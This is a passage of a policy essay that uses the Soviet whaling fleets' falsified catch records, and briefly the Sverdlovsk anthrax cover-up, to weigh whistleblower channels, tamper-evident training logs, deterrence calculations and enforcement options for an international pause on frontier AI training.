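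The North Pacific record took another twenty years. Researchers assumed that the fleets' reports had been shredded, until Yulia Ivashchenko found thousands of pages in Vladivostok archives. Her husband, Phillip Clapham, wrote in the Vashon Beachcomber that the work has made her "less than popular" with the current Russian government. The catch totals are still changing. Her 2014 paper with Clapham listed 681 North Pacific right whales, and ODU Magazine reports 762 from her later research.

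Researchers will probably never fill some gaps in the records. Tormosov's collection is the only large set of original forms that survives, so for most fleets researchers depend on summaries. These sometimes conflict, as the *Dalniy Vostok*'s did for 1967. When two reports agree and a third differs, researchers can guess that the third is wrong, but when a season has only a production report, they have nothing to compare it with.

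### A memoir in a desk drawer

Berzin had condemned the whaling for years, but only in secret documents, including annual reports sealed with wax. He kept his promise of secrecy and even served as the whaling expert for the regional office that checked publications for confidential data. He began to write openly only after the government declassified most of the documents.

He sent the manuscript to Brownell in 1995 and died the following year. Brownell couldn't read Russian and had no money for a translation, so he put it in his desk. About ten years later he gave it to Ivashchenko, whose English translation appeared in 2008.

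Although nobody was suppressing the memoir by then, it sat unused for more than a decade because the one person outside Russia who had it couldn't read it. A body that invites testimony about AI training would need translators and engineers ready to review it. Otherwise, a warning could go unread until after the training run had ended.

### The station manager's figures

Japanese insiders also came forward late. From 1999 the scientist Toshio Kasuya published a series of papers on false records at Japan's coastal stations, some of them with Brownell. In 2002 he and Kondo, a former station manager, gave the IWC's scientists the true catches of one coastal company for 1965 to 1978, 24 to 37 years after the whales were caught. Kondo's help was especially valuable because, as an insider, he could replace the false figures with real ones, which statistical tests on the published lengths could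 never have done.

The evidence about Japan's factory fleets is thinner. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite, secondhand, a 1995 account of catcher boats that killed several whales in a day and delivered only the largest. Crews had individual quotas and earned more for big whales. A later researcher, Watanabe, estimated that the practice left several hundred whales per fleet out of the statistics.

Yablokov also told Sidney Holt, one of the IWC's Committee of Three, that Japanese colleagues had unofficially described large-scale falsification on their own fleets, and that Soviet officials knew about it. Like the Japanese observers on Soviet ships, those officials kept quiet about the other side's cheating.

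### Why nobody told the IWC

Soviet law made it a crime to reveal the true reports or the data behind them. The fleets also gave their crews few chances to reveal them. In foreign ports, sailors went ashore in small groups, each with a Communist Party member or an officer to watch the others. Before the ships reached home, the crews were told what to say if anyone asked about the catch. Once, when his ship passed close to the Turkish coast, Mikhalev remarked to his captain that somebody might be tempted to swim ashore. The captain said he had orders to put the ship between the swimmer and the beach and, if that failed, to run the swimmer over.

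Most people also had a good job to protect. Whaling offered high pay, free food and a chance to buy foreign goods, and a sailor who misbehaved ashore could lose the document that allowed him to work at sea. The authorities stopped Mikhalev's pay for eight months when he and other biologists complained to them. Some years later he gave a ministry commission proof of the falsification, but the commission's report blamed nobody, and his career was essentially over.

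Criticising the industry was risky even for a national newspaper. In 1965 *Komsomolskaya Pravda* described how Alexei Solyanik, a celebrated fleet commander, mistreated his crews, though it did not mention the illegal catches. The scandal reached Leonid Brezhnev, and both Solyanik and the newspaper's chief editor lost their posts. The editor later spent 14 years as a correspondent in East Germany.

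Even if a whaler had managed to get a letter to the IWC, nobody there had the job of receiving it, checking it or protecting him. The convention didn't even give member governments a way to report each other, and whaling countries resisted any change. Most sightings of Soviet ships hunting out of season stayed in unpublished committee papers.

The huge unreported catches had ended 21 years before Yablokov disclosed them in Galveston. His disclosure corrected the science but came too late to save any whales from the fleets. A report about a secret training run would have to arrive within weeks or months to be of much use.

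### How many people would know?

A secret AI programme could be much smaller than a whaling fleet. The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its report on V3. It trained the model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the run had been illegal, not all 200 people would have needed to know, though a larger project would involve more people.

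We can roughly estimate from the fleets' record how rarely people report without protection. Between 1959 and 1972, the two largest fleets made a total of 24 Antarctic voyages, or at least 24,000 person-seasons at 1,000 people a voyage. No report from any of these people is known to have reached the IWC. If an event never happens in 24,000 independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 in 24,000, or 1 in 8,000 (the usual 95% limit). The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a secret project within a year, at that rate and at two higher ones.

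| Chance that each person reports in a year | 20 people know | 200 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 (upper limit from the Soviet fleets) | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These figures are crude. People on the same ship share the same fears, so they don't decide independently whether to speak out, and many deckhands may not have known which whales were protected. But the differences between the rows are large enough that the comparison holds even if the figures are well off. At the Soviet rate, even a project with 1,000 witnesses would probably stay secret for a year. If protection and rewards raised the rate to 1 in 100, a project with 200 witnesses would probably be exposed within that time.

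A serious objection to relying on witnesses is that a government could keep the team small and let AI systems do most of the research. If only 20 people knew the secret, each would need about a 1 in 10 chance of reporting it to give the same protection as 200 people with a 1 in 100 chance each. The 20 would also be the most loyal staff available and closely watched, so they would probably be less likely than average to report.

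Automation does less to hide the building, because people still have to obtain the chips, install them, connect the power and replace the parts that fail. If the agreement required owners to register every large cluster, an electrician who saw racks of AI chips at an unlisted address would have witnessed a violation, even without understanding the model.

Outsiders would find it harder to police rules about shares of compute in this way, because the building and the chips are legal. Only people who can tell what the machines are running would notice the cheating, and a highly automated company might have very few of them. Witnesses are therefore more useful for detecting hidden sites than for detecting misuse of declared ones, where the verifier will depend more on records.

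### Whom may an AI worker tell?

Several laws now protect some AI workers who report problems. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes electricians and most researchers.

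A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and stop companies from using contracts to make workers waive their right to report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Contracts had become an issue in 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. Such shares could give a well-paid engineer a stronger reason to stay silent than a bonus gave a Soviet sailor.

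The European Union's protection is wider. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The European AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

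China has no known law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Under rules from 2021, its market regulators may pay up to 1 million yuan to people, including insiders, who report serious violations by companies. Its state secrets law, which China tightened in 2024, would make it very dangerous to tell a foreign inspector about a government project.

All these laws direct workers mainly to authorities in their own country. That could work well when a company is deceiving its own government, but it would not have helped Mikhalev, who took his complaint to the minister in charge of the cheating. Under most of these laws, breaking an international pause would not in itself make a secret training run a reportable offence unless governments wrote the pause into national law.

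### An international channel

Verification researchers already count on witnesses. The report by Baker and colleagues describes three approaches that depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes, alongside the three technical ones described earlier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, includes whistleblowers among its ten methods and groups them with satellites as methods a country can use without the suspect's permission. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use interviews with researchers to help check compliance with its limits on research.

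Interviews may be the most practical place to start, because they can hide who gave inspectors information. An employee who contacts an inspector stands out if the company finds out. But if inspectors interview 50 randomly chosen people at every site, the company can't easily tell which of them said something useful. The interviews would have to take place without a manager or official in the room, since a Soviet sailor on shore leave with a Party member beside him would not have spoken freely to an inspector.

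Some witnesses would also need a way to leave the country. A Soviet weapons scientist exposed a secret programme only after defecting. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to take Iraqis and their families abroad for interviews. The parties to a pause could agree in advance to admit such witnesses, but a government planning to cheat would resist such a commitment, and even an honest one might fear losing its best engineers to a rival.

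Rewards could offset some of what a witness loses by coming forward. The American securities regulator pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million. If financial reports included compute disclosures, as Dean and Larsen suggest, that scheme could cover false ones, at least where they misled investors. No regulator could collect a fine from a government's secret programme, so the parties would need a common fund to reward witnesses. It would have to pay millions of dollars to compete with the value of a senior researcher's shares.

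Large rewards also attract false reports, and a rival government might plant one to get its inspectors into a competitor's building. The verifier should therefore ask for details it can check, such as an address, chip serial numbers or a supplier's name, before it demands an inspection. It shouldn't ask witnesses to bring out the model or its code, because governments would have good reason to prosecute witnesses who did, and the reporting channel would become a route for stealing technology.

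### Records that nobody can quietly burn

Tormosov's passports survived because he disobeyed the rules. A pause agreement could instead require every developer to keep its training records for a fixed period, in a form that reveals any changes.

The usual method is a chain of cryptographic fingerprints, the short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The computer calculates the fingerprint of each new log entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

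*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ the fingerprint before it, and H the public formula that produces the fingerprint. If someone later edits entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones change. The developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. Years later, an inspector can recalculate the chain from the stored log and check whether it matches the fingerprints that body received. Each fingerprint can be as short as 32 bytes, so 45 years of daily deposits would take up about half a megabyte.

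The fingerprints can prove that a deleted log once existed, but they can't restore it. The agreement would have to treat a missing log as a violation in itself. Otherwise, a cheat could destroy the evidence and accept a small fine for poor record-keeping. It would be safer to store an encrypted copy in a neutral archive and divide the key among, say, five countries, so that any three could open it together. The developer then couldn't destroy that copy or stop a later inspection, and no rival could read the developer's secrets on its own.

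Existing retention rules fall well short of this. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should keep a model's documentation for ten years after putting the model on the market. This documentation describes the model but doesn't include the machine's own log, and a secret model might never go on the market.

Developers would object to the cost of storing every saved copy of a large model, because each copy takes up perhaps two terabytes, far more than text logs. They could instead keep all the logs, the fingerprints of every saved copy, and the full contents of a random sample of copies. The verifier would choose the sample after the developer has deposited the fingerprints.

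Good records would also protect witnesses. If an engineer hands over an internal file that matches a fingerprint the company deposited months earlier, the company can't dismiss it as a forgery, and inspectors don't have to rely on the engineer's word or reveal who supplied it. If the file is genuine but contradicts the deposited log, the company has been keeping two sets of records, as the whaling fleets did. A site outside the agreement would deposit nothing, so a witness from there would still need other proof, such as photographs or chip serial numbers.

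## Responding to violations and deterring them

Some whaling countries suspected the Soviet Union of cheating within a few years of its first false report. Delegates complained privately, but no government made a formal accusation at the IWC, and the Soviet Union faced no consequences for its secret catches. Parties to a training pause could also detect a violation but fail to deter the next one if they had not agreed beforehand how to respond.

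### Talk in the corridors

In 1954 the British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried and failed to persuade other countries to boycott that year's IWC meeting in Moscow in protest at Soviet cheating. The suspicion rested mainly on sightings of Soviet crews killing whales out of season. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the Soviet Union was hiding relatively few kills at the time, and that general distrust of the country may explain part of the complaint. Salvesen was right about the cheating, but a neutral government could reasonably have dismissed his evidence.

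The complaints continued. Sidney Holt, who helped assess the Antarctic stocks in the early 1960s, recalled many comments in IWC committees and corridors about Soviet factory ships that were whaling before the season opened, after it closed, or in temperate waters. Nobody seems to have guessed how many whales the ships were catching illegally, though Ivashchenko and Clapham think the regularity of the sightings might have suggested a systematic programme.

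When nobody acts on suspicions of cheating, other parties can also become less willing to restrain themselves. In a 1959 paper quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham, the Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki mentioned the view that whalers might as well take all they could, since Soviet fleets would ignore the rules and kill whatever was left. Nishiwaki disagreed because he believed the Soviet Union would not deplete the stock on which its own industry depended. He was wrong, and anyone who expected the Soviet fleets to cheat had a reason to hunt harder.

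By 1963 the other members had much better evidence of violations, because the humpbacks south of Australia had collapsed. The IWC recorded the sharp rise in deaths but took no further action. One reason was that a delegate who had seen a Soviet ship where it shouldn't have been had nowhere to report the sighting and no right to an answer. Some of the countries that resisted changing this may have wanted to avoid scrutiny themselves, since Norwegian whalers also suspected Japan of breaking the size limits.

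Norway also kept silent because it feared that the Soviet Union would leave the whaling agreement if accused. The fear was realistic, since Norway and the Netherlands had just left over a dispute about national shares. With no agreed limit, each country set its own, and in the 1959–60 season the fleets took 15,512 Blue Whale Units, above the previous limit of 14,500. In 1960, Norwegian whalers discussed the Soviet cheating at the same meetings where they worked out their terms for rejoining. An open accusation might have wrecked the agreement they were trying to restore.

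Even if Norway had made the accusation and proved it, the IWC could not have punished anyone. The other countries could have retaliated by ignoring the limit too, but this was a weak threat. In 1959–60 the Norwegian, Dutch and British fleets could not catch even the amounts they had allowed themselves, so they had no spare capacity to retaliate. Killing more whales would also have reduced their own future catches.

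The countries that kept quiet wanted to keep the Soviet Union in the agreement. Their silence was therefore understandable, but it protected very little because Soviet fleets were ignoring the agreement. These countries might have judged differently if they had known the true catches, but nobody had the authority to find out what those were.

### American pressure over fish

American law provided the pressure that had some effect. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce can certify that a country's fishing, which includes whaling, "diminishes the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. The president may then ban fish imports from that country. In 1979 Congress added the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, under which a certified country automatically loses at least half of its fishing allocation within 200 miles of the American coast.

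The United States first used the threat against Japan and the Soviet Union together. In the 1973–74 season the IWC's quota for minke whales was 5,000. The Soviet Union took 4,000 and Japan 3,713, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Both had objected to the quota, so it did not bind them. Reportedly they had concluded that hunting the species to extinction and then converting the ships made more economic sense than years of small catches. The Secretary still certified both countries, because the law required only a finding that they had weakened the programme.

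No import ban followed. According to the Supreme Court's later summary in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al*, none of the certifications before the 1979 law led to sanctions, but after each one the president used the threat of sanctions to obtain a promise of future compliance. Congress lost patience with this practice and made the loss of fishing rights automatic. Soviet promises were also less reliable than they seemed, because at least some Soviet fleets kept falsifying their records for several years after 1972.

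Japan conceded further in the 1980s, when it could still lose its fishing rights in American waters. In 1984 it agreed with the United States to stop commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States would not certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the Secretary to certify Japan. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that the Secretary could reasonably prefer the certainty of Japan's promised compliance to the possibility that sanctions would work as well. Japan had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium on the condition that the conservation groups lost the case.

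A presidential message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985) compares how Japan and the Soviet Union behaved in the 1984–85 season. They had agreed to take about 3,000 minke whales each, which together would have exceeded the IWC's quota of 4,224. The United States told each country that it could take at most 1,941 whales within the quota. Japan kept to this limit, but the Soviet Union exceeded it.

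The Soviet Union lost half its fishing allocation in American waters. President Reagan (1985) declined to also ban imports of Soviet fish, because the Soviet Union could easily sell the main products, such as king crab, elsewhere and a ban could seriously harm American fishing interests. Soviet whaling ended two years later. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute its end to the moratorium and the high cost of keeping the fleet, so the lost fishing rights were probably a minor cause at most.

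By 1988 the threat had become much less effective against Japan too. The Secretary certified Japan over its new research whaling, which triggered the automatic penalty. But Japan no longer had any fishing allocation in American waters to cut, so the penalty was purely symbolic, as Sumi notes. Japan kept whaling in the Antarctic under research permits for three decades.

When the American laws worked, it was because the United States could act without a vote at the IWC and controlled something the other side wanted. The laws were of no use against secret catches. In each case the United States was responding to whaling it already knew about, and the largest Soviet deceptions had ended before it first used the laws.

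A threat to cut off AI chips would have the same weakness as the threat over fishing rights. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and China can't lose access it doesn't have. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would partly fix this by presuming approval of chip sales between members. A member that cheated would then have a supply to lose, although it would also own more chips by that time.

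### How likely must punishment be?

A simple calculation shows why both detection and response matter. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating if nobody stopped it, and would lose *C* if the others caught it in time and responded. Both amounts are relative to what it gets by complying. If the chance that they catch and punish it is *p*, cheating brings an average of

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*

This is negative, and honesty pays better, when

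*p* > *G*/(*G* + *C*)

If a government gains 100 from a violation that goes unpunished and loses 25 from one that is punished, the chance of punishment has to exceed 100/125, or 80%, to deter it. That would be very hard for any existing method to achieve. If the loss is 400, the chance has to exceed only 100/500, or 20%, so a verifier who misses most violations could still deter the government.

If a violator loses nothing by being caught, the threshold for deterrence is a 100% chance of detection, so better detection cannot deter it. The Soviet Union was close to this position in 1963. Better evidence about its catches would have raised the chance of detection, but its leaders had no reason to expect bad consequences.

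In practice, *p* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts. If inspectors would find 90% of violations but governments would respond to only one finding in ten, the chance of punishment is 9%, too low even in the easier case. Better sensors would hardly help. Raising the chance of a response from one in ten to one in four would raise the chance of punishment to 22.5%, just enough in the easier case.

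Penalties also have to reach the people who decide whether to comply. On the *Dalniy Vostok*, the fines for illegal whales were trivial compared with the bonuses for meeting the target. If violating an AI pause led only to sanctions on the state that did not affect its AI ministry, the ministry's managers would have a similar incentive to break the rules.

The amounts are much less certain for AI than for whaling. If a government believed that a secret lead in AI would give it lasting military dominance, its gain might be 10,000 on the same scale, and a loss of 400 would deter it only if the chance of punishment exceeded 96%. No plausible fine or tariff would be large enough to change that. The response would have to remove the gain, by disabling the chips or letting the other side catch up before the lead became decisive.

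### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much time the other side would have to respond to a secret violation. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI systems more capable for 36 months but continue safety research. The response window is the time between the start of a secret violation and the point when a response would come too late, which Gan takes to be when the follower reaches the leader's frozen level.

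(Elsewhere in this subject the window usually starts at detection. Gan starts it earlier, so the time spent detecting the violation uses up part of it.)

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the follower's original lag. In Gan's model, the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing ideas from the leader. It runs out of ideas to absorb as the gap closes, so it has to make the remaining progress through its own research, which is slower.

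Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, however, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research. After 24 months of honest compliance, the follower's capability is unchanged, but it could do its own research four times as fast. If it then began to cheat, it would catch up in 5.7 months. Anyone who looked only at the gap between the two countries' models would miss this change.

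A shorter window calls for faster detection, which costs more. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating without a response, but loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time and resumes development. By the formula above, the chance of timely detection has to reach 0.7/2.2, or 32%, to deter cheating.

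Inspectors have a 32% chance of uncovering a secret programme within 12 months if they work at a rate that would take about 31 months on average to find one. With less time, they have to work faster to have the same chance. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time for the follower to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find it | Cost of inspections to each country (at most 1.5) |
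|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

In the model, the cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them.

Gan considers two ways to postpone that date. The first is to also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases how much each country will give up for it. Using a simulation, he estimates that this requirement would cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement by about a third, and that cooperation would then hold until month 25.5.

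The second way is to halve the cost of monitoring, which extends cooperation to month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't break down at that point, because too little of the 36-month pause is left for a country that started cheating to catch up before everyone resumed, and the calculation no longer applies. Doubling the cost would rule out the agreement from the first day.

In the model, slow decisions shorten the time that cooperation lasts. If the leader needs one month to restart after it learns of a violation, cooperation holds only to month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, cooperation holds only to month 10.9. Rivals of similar strength have even less time. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, and relied on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the basic cost of monitoring, the agreement could then never begin.

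These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and he set the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date at month 18.9 would move to month 10.9. The model also leaves out false alarms, and its cost of monitoring doesn't include the secrets that inspections might reveal.

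The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing and capability stays frozen, a later violation will take less time. This suggests stopping the growth in compute, an option Gan doesn't model. The draft treaty would let its governing council limit the annual production of AI chips for this reason. If production only replaced chips that wore out, the time needed for a violation would stay roughly constant, but the limit would be a considerable burden on everyone who wanted more chips for permitted uses.

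Gan's definition of "too late" is also open to dispute. In his example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader resumes on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. The window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a country could use it for cyberattacks before the other side recovered.

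In Gan's model, the 32% threshold is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require inspectors to work six times as fast. This would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay. Governments that regard a single successful violation as catastrophic would need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a stronger reason to pay for it.

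The window for responding is at least long compared with a training run. A country with a large data centre could break the draft treaty's limit in an afternoon, but it would need months of experiments and larger runs to get ahead. A response that came too late to prevent the first violation could still keep the country from benefiting much from it.

### Can anyone punish a major power?

Many sceptics doubt that any of this would matter between great powers. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In reply, the Internet Governance Project (2026) repeated its earlier argument that, even if detection were reliable, there would be "no way for complying governments to enforce the pause agreement" on a large state that refused. It added that rival states would not open their hardware and software to inspection, and that an effective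 pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

The group was drawing on its experience of promoting a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but the rival states would not commit to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) accuses China specifically of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing them. On this view, a pause would mostly restrain the United States, where the courts would apply it.

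The ordinary penalties are weak against China and the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that existing proposals mostly rely on sanctions or on taking a violation to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Sanctions would hurt a large economy, but they work slowly, and governments can easily be deterred from imposing them by the harm to their own industries, as Reagan's reluctance to ban Soviet crab shows.

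The parties don't have to force anyone to comply, because if one side cheats, the other can resume training. Doing so requires no vote, court ruling or cooperation from the accused, and it takes away most of what the cheater hoped to gain. The whaling countries couldn't respond in an equivalent way, because their fleets had no spare capacity and the whales were running out. AI developers would still have their staff and chips. In Gan's model, resuming training is the only response to cheating.

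But the threat to resume deters violations only if the side that discovers one would prefer resuming to waiting, which depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In Gan's basic example, resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. He then tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind, so its threat to resume is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the shrinking window has ended cooperation.

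This is a serious problem for supporters of a pause. The governments most afraid of advanced AI would be the least believable when threatening to resume developing it, and a rival could exploit that. The sceptics don't raise this point, but it seems stronger than their general claim that powerful states can't be punished.

A government might hesitate to restart a dangerous race over 5,000 undeclared chips, but it could easily impose a smaller penalty, such as demanding that the other side surrender 10,000 chips. Under the draft treaty, a council that finds a violation can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest withdrawing a violator's licences to use compute, restricting its trade, or having the chips switch themselves off.

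A partial right to resume would also be more believable than a full one. If a country secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted computation, the agreement could allow the others one run of the same size, in a monitored data centre, and then return everyone to the old limit. This would erase the cheater's lead without setting off an open race. It would require a good estimate of what the cheater had gained, though, and it would still make everybody's models more capable, which the pause was meant to prevent.

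The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips also have some leverage, because they could stop deliveries to a violator. But the violator could still use the chips it had already installed, and China is building its own supply chain, so this penalty will probably weaken over time, much as the threat over fishing rights did.

The quickest response would be technical. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a more favourable arrangement in which the signatories jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its own key. A response could then take minutes instead of the month or two that is so damaging in Gan's model. The paper assumes, however, that governments won't have this ability. It would be hard to persuade a government to let its rival switch off computers that run its hospitals and banks, and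 a country with a hidden site would leave the locks off the chips there.

The most severe responses the draft treaty allows are "protective actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The country that acts must explain publicly what it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The threat of such actions might be credible against a small state. But two nuclear powers are unlikely to trust each other to keep that promise, and a threat that could lead to nuclear war may be no more believable than a threat to resume the race.

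A pause could be useful even though the sceptics are right that nobody could compel the United States or China to honour it. The response to a violation only has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Whether it could do that depends on how much each government fears a renewed race and how much it expects to gain from cheating. This argument is much less convincing if many countries and companies can cheat, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to happen as dangerous abilities require less compute. The United States could hardly resume training every time a small company broke the rules.

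### Seven days after an alarm

The first sign of a violation will usually be ambiguous, such as a data centre that draws too much power, a shipment of chips that never arrived, or an anonymous message. At this stage, the whaling countries could only say nothing or accuse a superpower of fraud. A pause agreement that obliges every party to answer routine questions would let countries look into a suspicion without first making an accusation.

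Under the draft treaty, a country with a concern sends it to the other country and to the governing council. The other country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can call for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

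Inspectors could therefore be inside the building about a week after the first complaint, if the council acted at once. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the treaty that bans chemical weapons, which allows ten days for the first answer, and they think even five days may be too long. By comparison, the IWC met once a year and often postponed difficult questions until the next meeting.

The council is the weak point. A challenge inspection requires its consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. Each could still use its intelligence services and act on its own judgment. The veto would be a bigger problem for smaller members, and if the two powers preferred not to embarrass each other, the council could stay silent about violations, as the IWC did. Excluding the accused country from the vote would be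 an obvious improvement, but it might also stop either power from signing.

The agreement should also specify what happens to the disputed machines until the dispute is resolved. The host could switch off the suspect data centre or restrict it to work that inspectors can verify, without admitting a violation, and could receive compensation under the agreement if the suspicion proved unfounded. A week's interruption would cost an honest operator some money, but it would delay a dishonest operator's prohibited training.

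### When the accusation is false

Faster and harsher responses make false alarms more harmful. Serious violations will probably be rare, and when violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is running a secret programme, and a test detects 90% of such programmes but also gives a false alarm for 5% of honest countries. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 would involve a secret programme and the test would detect 18 of them, but it would also give a false alarm in 49 of the other 980. Only about 27% of alarms would be correct.

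A second test with the same error rates would raise this to 87% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. That might justify taking away some chips but would still be too low for a military strike. It makes sense to respond to weak evidence with minor, reversible steps, such as questions and inspections, and to save severe penalties for violations that several kinds of evidence confirm.

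False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest country has a chance *f* of receiving the penalty by mistake, compliance is worth less to it, and the chance of punishment for a cheat now has to exceed

(*G* + *fC*)/(*G* + *C*)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, the threshold was 20%. It rises to 28% if honest countries face a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, and to 44% if they face a 30% chance. A government that expects to be punished whatever it does has little reason to comply and may decide not to join.

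Some false accusations would be deliberate. A country that wanted to resume training could accuse its rival first and use the finding as an excuse, or it could demand inspections in order to look inside a competitor's data centres. The draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country and requires both sides to approve the inspectors. It also allows complaints about the misuse of protective actions. The council can penalise a country whose action it finds unnecessary or disproportionate, although a review after a bombing would come too late to save the data centre.

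Negotiators could place a burden on the accuser. A country that demanded an inspection might have to open a similar site of its own at the same time. This would discourage a government that only wanted to learn secrets, but would matter little to one with a genuine concern. The burden has to stay small, however. Norway kept quiet about the Soviet fleets because an accusation seemed too risky, and a rule that punished every mistaken complaint would give the next government in its position another reason to stay silent.

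## Testing the lessons on other broken bans

Whaling is one case, and some of its lessons might depend on peculiarities of whales or the IWC. Three other secretly broken bans offer a rough test, because compliance was checked very differently in each. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Scientists who routinely measure the air noticed that somebody was still making CFC-11, a banned gas.

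### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons. It permits protective and other peaceful work, so a state may legally keep and study dangerous microbes. It set up no inspectorate and at first required no regular reports. A government that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

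The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the convention's official text. It was also expanding a secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Officials told the programme's tens of thousands of workers that the Americans were secretly doing the same, much as the commissar on Mikhalev's ship had told him that every whaling country cheated.

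In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because people can catch anthrax that way. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and didn't believe the answer, but it had no right to send inspectors. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the story to American scientists, some of whom found it convincing.

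Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes when the KGB took the hospital's records. The samples showed that victims had breathed the spores in, which contradicted the meat story. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought that story plausible, began to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

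Other governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States protested only in private, partly to protect their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. This resembled Norway's silence about the whaling fleets. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them and denied everything.

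Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia acknowledged the illegal programme. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

This case supports the earlier estimate of how rarely people report without protection. If 30,000 people worked in the programme from 1975 to 1989, the rate was one defector in about 450,000 person-years. That rate is uncertain because intelligence agencies may have had other sources and many employees knew only their own part of the work. But it is far below the upper limit of 1 in 8,000 from the whaling fleets.

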